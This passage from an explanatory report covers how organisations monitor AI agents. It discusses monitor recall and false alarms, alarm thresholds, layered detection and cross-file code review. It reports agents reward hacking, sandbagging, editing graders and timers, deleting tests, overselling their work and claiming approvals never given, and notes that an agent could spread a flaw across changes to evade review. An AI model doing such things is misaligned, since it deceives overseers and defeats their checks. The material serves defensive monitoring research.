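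A monitor that searches a record is an agent, and its context grows as it works. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* reports that, on the hardest of three search benchmarks, 53% of Qwen3.5's runs ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer it was unsure of, long before its context was full. Telling it to continue made almost no difference. A monitor that failed this way could report finding no misbehaviour after searching only part of the log.

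Removing old material from the model's context worked better. The table gives average accuracy on the three benchmarks for two models and some of the seven methods tested.

| What happens to older material | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| It all stays | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| The model summarises it at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Only the last tool result stays | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| The last three turns stay in full, with summaries added when needed | 62.9% | 60.2% |
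| Sub-agents do the searching and return only summaries | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Sub-agents worked well for Qwen3.5, the stronger agent, but were the weakest of the seven methods for GLM-4.7. They also changed how Qwen3.5 failed. On the hardest benchmark, the share of runs in which it gave up or ended in doubt fell from 53% to 6%, while the share in which it hit a limit without answering rose from 0% to 30%. This is an improvement for a monitor, since a missing verdict is at least easy to notice. The average number of tool calls rose from 22 to 57.

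### Grouping actions to find the unexpected

All these methods work best when someone knows roughly what to look for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. They had noticed that when an agent looked up the official solution in a project's change history, Claude Opus 4.6 called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it.

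Hodoscope compares groups of runs, such as several models on the same benchmark. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out names that belong to a particular project. The tool converts the summaries into lists of numbers and places them on a map where similar actions lie close together. It then calculates, for every point on the map,

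difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

If 8% of one model's actions fall in a region where the other models average 1%, the region stands out, and a person reads a few of the actions there. The tool can also rank actions for review, giving priority to those in distinctive regions while selecting from across the map.

On the coding benchmark Commit0, Zhong and colleagues looked into a region where the model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out and found that agents could recover the deleted code from the project's history. Nobody had reported this fault before. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Across three test sets, a reviewer following the tool's ranking would reach a confirmed case within about four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91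 under random sampling, depending on the set.

The method needs a comparison group, and it works poorly if every group misbehaves equally often or if only one run misbehaves. It would also be a poor way to catch the hotel agent, because the summaries deliberately omit names like "guests" and "9026". The move would appear among thousands of harmless attempts to free disk space.

People can add what they learn from the map to a monitor's prompt, but this doesn't always help. Adding six examples of cheating raised GPT-4.1's recall at a 5% false positive rate from 36% to 44%, but lowered that of GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on those particular tricks.

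### Matching the method to the evidence

An organisation can combine methods. Using chunks, a full pass and running notes together would cost about $29 for a million-token transcript, but their false alarms would also add up. The table shows which method to try first for each kind of evidence and which to avoid relying on. "Experiment" means that a test, often on shorter texts or older models, supports the choice, and "reasoning" means that the choice follows only from how the methods work. No experiment described here compares how well these methods detect chains of harmless-looking steps in long agent transcripts.

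| Kind of evidence | Try first | Avoid relying on |
|---|---|---|
| One telling line | Separate chunks, or repeated passes during the run (experiment) | One full pass over a very long transcript (experiment) |
| A report that conflicts with earlier events | A check of each claim against the record (experiment) | Separate chunks (experiment, on short documents) |
| A total, a count or a missing action | A program, with a model to label entries where needed (experiment) | A separate verdict on each chunk (reasoning) |
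| A chain of steps that each look harmless | A full pass with a list of the user's restrictions, then a search for every file and account involved (reasoning) | General summaries (experiment, on agents' own summaries) |
| An unexpected habit in one group of runs | Grouped summaries of actions, which a person reviews (experiment) | A prompt that lists only known misbehaviour (experiment, one example) |
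| Evidence outside the transcript | Another record, such as an access log (experiment) | Any way of reading the transcript alone (mathematical proof) |

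## Reviewing a codebase for problems that span files

The code an agent writes can stay in use for years after the transcript ends, so someone has to review it too. Its worst flaws may involve several files that each look fine alone. Finding these flaws is similar to finding misbehaviour distributed across a transcript. It is easier in some ways, because a reviewer can follow many of the links between files mechanically and run the code to see what it does.

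### How code differs from a transcript

A monitor can read a transcript's events in the order they happened, but a codebase has no such order. One reviewer might start with the file that launches the program and another with the tests. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) gave models whole software projects to read with the files sorted alphabetically, which doesn't indicate which files work together.

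Explicit links between files make up for much of this. A file that uses a function from another file normally has to import it and call it by name, so an ordinary program can list every place that calls the function. It can also trace data flow, the path a value takes from where it enters the system to where it leaves. Nothing comparable connects "guests" with "customers" in the migration transcript. Some links in code are harder to trace, such as when two programs may share a database table but neither calls the other.

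A reviewer can run code to test a suspicion, whereas a transcript records a single run that is already over. For example, a reviewer who suspects that invoices are wrong can generate one and check the total.

### A defect in three files

Suppose a city charges a 5% tax on hotel stays, and a hotel's booking system contains these three files. The right-hand column shows the result for a room with a base price of €100, booked for two nights.

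| File | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rates.py | nightly rate = base price × 1.05 | €105.00 |
| quote.py | quote = nightly rate × number of nights | €210.00 |
| invoice.py | invoice = quote × 1.05 | €220.50 |

The guest should pay €210 but pays €220.50, because the system adds the tax twice. Someone who reads only rates.py and quote.py sees a price that includes tax, as a website price should. Someone who reads only quote.py and invoice.py will naturally assume the quote excludes tax. The files rates.py and invoice.py both add 5%, but neither refers to the other, so they could be adding it to different amounts.

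To find the defect, a reviewer has to establish four things:

- The 1.05 in rates.py is the city tax and not, say, a seasonal increase.
- The amount from rates.py reaches invoice.py by way of quote.py.
- The 1.05 in invoice.py is the same tax.
- The city charges the tax only once.

A program can establish the second fact by following the calls. Establishing the first and third depends on names, comments or documentation. The fourth is about the city and may not appear anywhere in the code. If the second 5% were a service charge, all three files would be correct.

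### What the code does and what it is for

The psychologist Nancy Pennington proposed in 1987 that programmers form two mental models of a program. One represents the program text, meaning the operations and the order in which they run. The other is the programmer's version of a situation model, and it represents what the program is for in terms of the things it deals with, such as guests, nights and taxes.

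In Pennington's first experiment, 80 professional programmers read short programs. Tests of their comprehension and memory suggested they had organised what they read by the order of operations more than by purpose. In the second, 40 programmers studied and modified longer programs. They again grasped the order of operations first, but what they understood best later seemed to depend on their task.

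A reviewer with only the first kind of model could describe all three hotel files accurately and see nothing wrong with them, because the defect is a mismatch between the code and what the invoice is supposed to be.

Purpose matters even more when the reviewer has to judge whether a flaw was deliberate. In an innocent version, rates.py once held prices without tax, and an agent added the tax so that the website would show full prices. It never looked at invoice.py. In a dishonest version, the agent had read invoice.py an hour before making the change. It also changed a test's expected total from €210 to €220.50 and described this as a rounding fix.

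The three files are identical in both versions. A reviewer can tell from them that guests pay too much, but the evidence of intent is in the change history and the agent's transcript. A company that reviews only the finished code will therefore struggle to tell a careless agent from a dishonest one.

### Two rewrites in 2026

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. As Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts, the original had 535,496 lines of code, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. The new version passed all of Bun's tests and went into the main codebase after 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

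GitHub's rewrite was larger but slower. It moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust and took more than 800,000 lines of new code, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. Coding agents wrote most of the code for roughly $120,000 in tokens. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

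At five seconds a line, one person would need about 28 working weeks to read the code once, nearly twice as long as the rewrite itself took. At the earlier rate of 70,000 lines per million tokens, each of the two new codebases comes to about 11 million tokens. Feeding one of them to Fable 5.2 once would cost only about $90, but the code would fill the model's context window 11 times over, so a model has to read it in parts or search it with tools.

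A reviewer has to use the calls and data flow to choose which files to read together, because there are too many combinations to check them all. Bun, for example, had 1,448 Zig files, which make about 505 million possible sets of three.

A rewrite is also unusually easy to review, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, says rewrites suit agents for this reason, but that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. For a new product, a reviewer has to work out the intended behaviour from documents and conversations.

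Agents can also satisfy the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. Sumner's workflow included an instruction to get every part of Bun to compile (translate without errors into a runnable program). Claude began replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

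### Reading a whole project in one prompt

LongCodeBench tests how well models understand code when they receive it as one long text, without tools. Its first half has 443 multiple-choice questions about 98 software projects, drawn from discussions among the projects' users and developers. Rando and colleagues found that general programming knowledge was enough to answer 64% of the questions they first generated, so they removed any that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code.

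The second half has 600 real bugs. The model receives a description of the bug, the files that need changing and enough other files from the project to reach a set length. It has one attempt to write a fix, which counts only if it passes all the relevant tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or successful fixes for some of the models.

| Model and task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 256,000 | 1 million |
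|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75.2 | 71.7 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixes | 23 | 22 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixes | 29 | 15 | 3 | too long |

At longer lengths, these models answered questions almost as well but were much worse at fixing bugs. The comparison is rough because each length used different questions and bugs, and those used at longer lengths may have been harder for other reasons. All three models are also long out of date. Still, the pattern suggests that a model can be broadly familiar with a large project yet fail at work that requires knowing exactly how its parts fit together.

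The multiple-choice scores probably overstate the models' ability as well. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models in Long-Context Code*, asked LongCodeBench questions with and without the four options. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80.5% right with the options and 42.5% without them. Lucky guesses can't explain the whole drop, because a model that could answer 74% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 80.5% with the options and about 74% without them.

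Some of the remaining gap may come from the grading. A second model marked the open answers against a single reference answer, and a question taken from an online discussion can have more than one good answer. The lower score, for open answers, is still more relevant to code review, because a reviewer isn't given a list of possible defects that includes the right one.

Maharaj and colleagues also wrote 114 questions about four large Java projects and asked the same ones at every length, which better isolates the effect of length. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.9% at 32,000 tokens and 69.3% at about a million. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell further, from 64.0% to 53.5%. On COBOL pricing software for Medicare, the US health programme, Pro scored 62.3% at 32,000 tokens and 32.0% at 512,000. The effect of length therefore depends heavily on the model and the code. Irrelevant code alongside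 the code they needed also easily misled the models.

### Vulnerabilities in one function and across a repository

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Many tests of whether models can find vulnerabilities show the model a single function, which is a named block of code. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) explains that this often can't work because a function's safety may depend on what the code that calls it has already checked, or on what other parts of the program do at the same time, so the same lines can be safe in one project and dangerous in another.

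PrimeVul, a well-known vulnerability dataset, leaves out fixes that changed several functions so that each example stands on its own. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities that span files. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* reports that adding surrounding code to the prompt without selecting the relevant parts did not solve the problem of finding such vulnerabilities. This fits Maharaj and colleagues' finding that irrelevant code misleads models.

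An organisation can adapt newer test designs to measure how far its own reviewer looks beyond a single function. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Ribeiro and Assunção, 2026) describes a test built from 509 real vulnerabilities, in which models saw a function alone, with the functions that call it, or with the functions it calls. In the hotel example, even the last of these could provide too little context. The invoice function calls the quote function, which calls the function that adds the first tax, so a reviewer has to follow the calls two steps.

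Agents can follow such chains themselves. *VulnGym* (2026) has coding agents trace outside data through real projects, from where it enters to the unsafe operation it reaches. The benchmark marks the relevant code along the way, so testers can see where an agent failed to follow the path. Checking the path in this way resembles the earlier method of asking a monitor about each fact separately.

As with transcripts, a correct verdict can rest on the wrong reason. *Antaeus* (2026), a study of flaws in program logic, warns that counting a tool as correct whenever it flags the faulty function would overstate how well it understood the flaw. *DREA* (2026) therefore also checks whether the model's explanation matches the documented one. It uses 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, so a reviewer gains no advantage by flagging everything.

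### Research code that gives the wrong result

Research code is hard to review because a program can run without errors and still not do what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 mismatches between scientific papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real, reported by users or by people trying to reproduce the results, and the rest are synthetic. Of the 22 models tested, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%).

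Models did particularly badly when the input was long or the paper left something out. Checking each statement in the paper against the code can't reveal an omission. *Dude* (2026) describes a system that also checks the code against the paper, with one agent picking out notable features of the code and another looking for them in the paper.

That second direction can produce many trivial reports, since no paper describes every line of its code. How much a line matters depends on what the paper is about. Storing numbers at lower precision, for example, matters greatly in a paper about saving memory but hardly at all in one about a new model design. Dude therefore filters its findings by relevance to the paper, which is again a judgement about purpose.

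The real mismatches in SciCoQA were presumably mostly accidents, and all were visible enough for somebody to report. Deliberate changes may be harder to find. *ASMR-Bench* (2026) tested reviewers on nine machine-learning research projects, some altered to give misleading results. The best reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked a random altered project as more suspicious than a random unaltered one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its first suggested repair was right in 42% of cases. People working with AI assistance also struggled. Scores like these could help reviewers decide which projects to examine first, but they are far too low to clear a project of suspicion.

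### AI vulnerability finders on real projects

Results from working software look much better. Curl, a tool for transferring data, has billions of installations, and its code is among the most heavily audited in the world. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), written by curl's lead developer, describes how AI reports have changed. The early ones were worthless, with invented functions and crashes that never happened. So many arrived that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026.

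The later reports were numerous and mostly accurate. Stenberg now considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A report may describe a real mistake in the code that no attacker could exploit. Several people may also run the same tools and submit the same finding. Maintainers take hours to days to assess each report, and the better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

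GitHub and Microsoft tried to spare maintainers this work in a pilot that covered six open source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is at most one report for every 20 findings. Some of the other findings were presumably duplicates or too minor to report rather than false alarms, but the difference hardly matters to someone who has to read the raw output.

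Repairing a flaw that spans files is harder than finding it. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, cites a study by the software company 1Password. The study examined AI fixes for complex vulnerabilities whose repair involved several files, functions or code paths. Only 26.0% of the fixes fully resolved the problem without changing the program's behaviour, and 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

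The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the study and found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning setting. By its count, 86% of the fixes blocked the attack that the study supplied, but this measures something different from the study's own figure. A fix can block one attack and leave another route to the same flaw open, so 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of sound repairs.

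### Finding some flaws and finding all of them

These tools' success is good evidence that agents can combine information from several files. Curl's developers had used human reviewers, automated analysis and constant testing for years, so few of the remaining bugs can have been obvious from a single line. Agents that open files, follow calls and run experiments seem to do much better than the older models that read a whole project in one prompt.

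But the results also reflect how easy the goal is to meet. A vulnerability finder succeeds if it reports any real flaw, and it can ignore files it doesn't understand. A company that wants to know whether an agent has sabotaged its code needs the reviewer to find one particular flaw, or to establish that there isn't one. Suppose a codebase has ten flaws and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each. It will find about nine of them, which looks impressive, but the chance that it finds all ten is only

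0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A clean result can be weak evidence that a codebase has few bugs left. In curl, every earlier method had presumably stopped finding much before a new one found many more bugs.

Two independent reviews allow a rough estimate of what remains. If one reviewer finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is

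40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different flaws, so about ten remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Two models with similar training will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to find than others, so the estimate is most useful for ordinary mistakes.

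### What tests and static analysis add

Tests run the code and compare the result with an expected one. Bun's test suite makes more than a million such comparisons, and because it is written in TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version without being translated. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the team has fixed.

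Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig ran a check that also added a file to a list Bun's development server needs. The Rust translation would look almost perfect to a reviewer comparing the two lines. But Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, while the Rust command runs only in versions for developers, so the released version never added the file to the list.

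Static analysis examines code without running it, for example to check whether a program can use memory it has already released. Rust's compiler does this for most code, and Sumner chose the language largely for that reason. Static analysis covers every path through the code, including those no test runs, but it finds only the kinds of mistake it has rules for. It would not flag the double charge on the hotel's invoice, because adding 5% twice is valid code.

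Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. After the rewrite had passed the full test suite, Bun's team ran 100 billion fuzz tests on the parts that read structured text, which led to about 15 proposed fixes, and completed 11 rounds of AI security review and acted on the findings.

A test also needs a correct expected answer. If an agent writes a test for the invoice by running the code and recording €220.50, the test will pass while the error remains and fail when someone fixes it. Somebody who knows the tax rules has to supply the correct amount, €210.

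### Reviewing changes one at a time

Most teams review code as it changes. The reviewer sees a diff, which lists the added and removed lines, and approves it or asks for corrections. This keeps the reading manageable, though not always short. If all of GitHub's new Rust code arrived through its 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each.

Reviewing code one change at a time can catch problems that reach beyond the diff. In one example from Bun, the new code passed memory to a library called libuv and then freed it, although libuv would still use it a moment later. The code compiled without errors. A separate copy of Claude, which saw only the diff and was told to assume the code was wrong, found the mistake. It could do this because libuv is public and well known, so the model had probably learned in training how the library behaves. It would have no such knowledge of a company's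 private code, such as the hotel's invoice.py.

More context helps a model find problems that span files. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that Copilot's review agent also reads the discussions and pull requests linked to a change, so it can catch code that looks reasonable alone but doesn't do what the project requires.

Some problems can't be traced to a single change. During the Bun port, an agent set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of the correct 2,048, with a comment saying the value was temporary until a later phase. A reviewer had little reason to object, because temporary values are acceptable in an unfinished port. Nobody replaced the value later, and no diff showed the omission. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached the limit. The smaller blocks also exposed an old mistake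 from the Zig version that had been practically impossible to trigger.

A reviewer could miss the double tax in a similar way. A change that adds the tax to rates.py is sensible in itself, and invoice.py isn't in the diff because nobody edited it.

| Check | Would it find the double tax? |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | No, but it can show that the invoice depends on rates.py |
| A test based on the code's current output | No |
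| A test based on the tax rules | Yes |
| Review of the change to rates.py | Only if the reviewer looks up what uses the nightly rate |
| Review of the whole path from price to invoice | Yes, if the reviewer knows that the tax applies once |

An agent that wanted to hide a flaw could exploit this gap by spreading the flaw over several changes, each with a good reason. To guard against this, a company can also review the finished code at intervals, following one path at a time, such as money from price to invoice or customer data from the booking form to storage. The reviewer then reads unchanged files as well as new ones. The company can start with the paths where a hidden flaw would do the most damage.

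## Setting alarm thresholds and passing cases to human reviewers

The organisation has to decide how high a monitor's suspicion score must be before a person looks at the case. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but also gives reviewers more harmless cases to read. Where to set it depends mainly on how many false alarms the reviewers have time to check.

### Why the false positive rate decides what is affordable

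Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, and the agent misbehaves in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 950 of the bad transcripts and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then have 50,900 cases to read, fewer than 2% of which contain misbehavior.

Perfect recall would hardly change this, since it would flag only 50 more real cases. Lowering the false positive rate makes far more difference. In the table, recall stays at 95% and each review is assumed to take ten minutes, which is optimistic for a long transcript.

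| False positive rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,900 | 1.9% | 8,483 hours |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% | 1,823 hours |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,949 | 48.7% | 325 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,050 | 90.5% | 175 hours |

In practice, recall falls as the threshold rises, so the company has to decide how many more false alarms it will accept to catch one more real case. The table below shows an invented monitor that scores each of the same million transcripts from 0 to 10. The last column compares each threshold with the one in the row above.

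| Scores flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Extra false alarms per extra bad run caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 55% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 8 or more | 75% | 1% | 45 |
| 6 or more | 87% | 5% | 333 |
| 3 or more | 95% | 20% | 1,873 |

Finding the last 80 bad runs takes far more effort than finding the first 550. A company can also set the threshold by how many cases its reviewers can handle. If three reviewers can each handle 40 cases a day and the agents produce 20,000 transcripts a day, the monitor can flag at most 120 transcripts, or 0.6%.

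Alarm thresholds are harder to set for long transcripts because false alarms on separate chunks add up, so a threshold that suits short transcripts may not suit long ones. Long cases also take longer to review, especially if the reviewer has to check several passages that are far apart.

### What monitors achieve at 5% false positives

An organisation needs human-labelled transcripts to choose a threshold. METR's *MALT* (2025), which supplied the transcripts for the chunking experiment, is the best-known public collection. It covers 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks, and about two thirds of the runs are public. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 runs by hand and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest.

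For reward hacking, METR found 103 runs in which an agent tried to get around the rules of a task without being told to. METR prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce nearly all the sandbagging examples, then had another model edit Claude's reasoning so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

The monitors read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk, and gave a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that it could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during one of its evaluations. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. That can be good enough for an evaluation. If 50 of 1,000 runs involved reward hacking, reviewers would get about 91 alarms, and nearly half would be real. On the company's million sessions, the same monitor would raise far too many false alarms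 to review.

A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), keeping METR's prompt as close to the original as possible. They used two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors now caught nearly all the reward hacking, but still only around 80% of the sandbagging.

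The difference probably comes from the evidence each behaviour leaves. An agent that cheats on a test usually leaves the cheating in its code. In one run that every monitor detected, OpenAI's o3 found that it shared a software package with the grading program and edited the scoring function to pass everything. An agent that holds back may leave only a poor result. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, detection of sandbagging got worse, while detection of reward hacking hardly changed, although few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide. METR also warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from single transcripts, and that its prompted examples are often obvious. The 80% could therefore be too high for subtle cases, yet close to the best result achievable from these transcripts.

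### Cases that no threshold recovers

Some missed runs scored far below any useful alarm threshold. In one of METR's runs, an agent told to make a program faster instead altered the scoring program's clock, so that the measured time shrank by a factor of a thousand. A comment in the code described this as a "performance trick". The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". Catching this run would require a threshold of 0, which would flag every transcript in the collection.

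METR also found that monitors rarely use the middle of the scale, though GPT-5 spread its scores more than the others did. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 10 to 8% of harmless transcripts and a score of 0 to the rest. No threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%, so the company can only accept 8% or switch the monitor off. Averaging the scores from several readings of each transcript, as Pramod and colleagues do, can create intermediate scores, but only where the scores differ between readings.

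A monitor can also miss problems by refusing to label a transcript. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. They suspect a different prompt would have solved this, as neutral wording did for Claude Haiku 4.5. A monitoring system that recorded such refusals as "no alarm" would have zero recall on those transcripts.

MALT is also too small to show that a monitor's false positive rate is low enough for heavy traffic. A monitor with no false alarms on all 1,014 reviewed harmless runs could still have a true rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million sessions. METR presumes the other 8,229 runs are harmless but did not review them. It expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6% on these runs. To measure a very low rate with them, somebody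 would have to read the transcripts the monitor flags and correct the labels.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate doesn't require finding every case, because an analyst who knows a monitor's error rates can correct for them:

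share of bad runs = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 23% of transcripts, about 20% of the transcripts are bad. This estimate is reliable when bad transcripts are this common. If the real false positive rate were 5.1%, the estimate would be 19.9%.

The formula is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. If 0.1% of runs are bad, the same small error in the false positive rate would give an estimate of 0.21%, about double the true figure. If the real false positive rate were 4.9%, the estimate would fall below zero. People then have to read some of the flagged cases. Of 1,000 alarms drawn at random from the 50,900 in the first example, about 19 would be real. Scaling this up to all the alarms and allowing for the 5% of bad runs that the monitor misses gives an estimate of 0.1%, with a range of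 roughly 0.06% to 0.16%. Reading the sample would take one reviewer about four weeks, compared with four years for every alarm.

Both methods still depend on knowing the monitor's recall. If the monitor catches 95% of obvious misbehaviour but only 20% of distributed misbehaviour, an estimate that assumes 95% recall for both will count only about a fifth of the distributed cases.

The Transluce study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied a monitor to 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and some from the research organisation's own staff. Transluce looked for overselling, in which the agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens tests, reviews or other checks without the user's permission. Sessions counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent,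 showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not get to work. Other agents merged code without authorisation or claimed an approval a reviewing agent had never given.

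At rates this low, false alarms could easily account for the whole result. Zhang therefore put most of the effort into the rubric, the written instructions that the judging model follows. Claude Fable drafted it from a plain description of the behaviour, annotated transcripts, and examples of good rubrics for other behaviours. The researchers then checked the draft and rewrote parts by hand. The final rubric defines the behaviour, gives a procedure for deciding, and includes worked examples from sessions that people had spot-checked. The judge must also flag difficult cases and separate severe cases from mild ones. Two further refinement steps focused on false positives among the severe cases.

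Transluce's own sessions provide another check on the judge. Their 0.0% rate means that the judge reported severe monitor evasion in at most one of the 3,671 sessions, so its false positive rate for severe cases on that traffic is almost certainly below 0.2%. Unless the judge is much more prone to false positives on SWE-chat sessions, they can't explain much of the 1.9% rate there. But the comparison is not evidence of high recall. A rubric written to avoid false positives probably misses some severe cases, and the true rates may well be higher.

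### Passing cases through several layers

Few organisations can afford to have their best model read everything, and none can have people do so. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers, in order: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find, aiming to intervene before an incident grows.

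Activation probes differ from every monitor described so far because they don't read the transcript. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally as it works and estimates whether some property is present. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it cheaply and in real time. (Goodfire sells tools for examining the inside of models.)

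Probes might help with distributed misbehaviour. Nothing in the entry that moves batch-04 to account 9026 looks wrong, but an agent that knows it is breaking the user's rule may represent this internally as it makes the entry. A probe could then detect the violation without having to connect the entry to the rule from the text. It would fail if the agent had forgotten the rule, and Goodfire's result concerns reward hacking, so it doesn't establish that probes would work here.

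Layers mainly help by reducing false alarms. Their main drawback is lower recall, because any layer can discard a real case. The following figures are invented and describe a system of this general kind, not OpenAI's actual performance. The system starts with the same million transcripts, and each layer receives only what the previous one passed on.

| Layer | Bad runs passed on | Bad runs left | Harmless runs passed on | Harmless runs left |
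|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 95% | 950 | 5% | 49,950 |
| Model reviewer | 90% | 855 | 10% | 4,995 |
| Investigative agent | 95% | 812 | 20% | 999 |
| Automated investigation | 95% | 772 | 50% | 500 |

Reviewers now receive 1,272 cases instead of 50,900, and about 61% are real. But no layer passes on fewer than nine bad runs in ten, and the system as a whole still loses 23% of them:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

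If human reviewers recognise 95% of the real cases they see, the final figure is 73%. For long cases, 95% may be too high, because people in the reading experiments often missed contradictions in stories of under 200 words.

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if each one is measured on the cases that reach that layer, rather than on the full set of attacks. Two layers that each catch 90% of the full set will together pass on 90% of the attacks if they miss the same ones, but only 80% if they miss different ones. The safest test is to send attacks in at the start and count how many come out at the end.

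A company can also run two monitors side by side and pass on anything that either one flags. This raises recall if they miss different cases, but it adds false alarms. Side-by-side monitors therefore make most sense early in the system, where a discarded case gets no further review, with strict filtering left for later stages.

### Testing the whole system

OpenAI evaluates its monitoring by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Each method can miss problems. Recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, and simulated attacks and red-teaming cover only the attacks that people and models devise.

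Audits of ordinary traffic avoid both problems, but they find few bad runs because bad runs are so rare. In the invented example, the four layers discard 228 bad runs along with nearly all the harmless ones. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen discarded transcripts would expect to find about two bad ones. An audit of that size could reveal a disastrous failure, but it could hardly distinguish 77% recall from 90%.

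According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. This doesn't show that the monitor catches most bad transcripts, because employees may notice only the obvious ones. Suppose a company has 100 bad transcripts and employees notice ten. If the monitor catches those ten and 40 of the others, it has flagged everything the employees flagged, but its recall is 50%.

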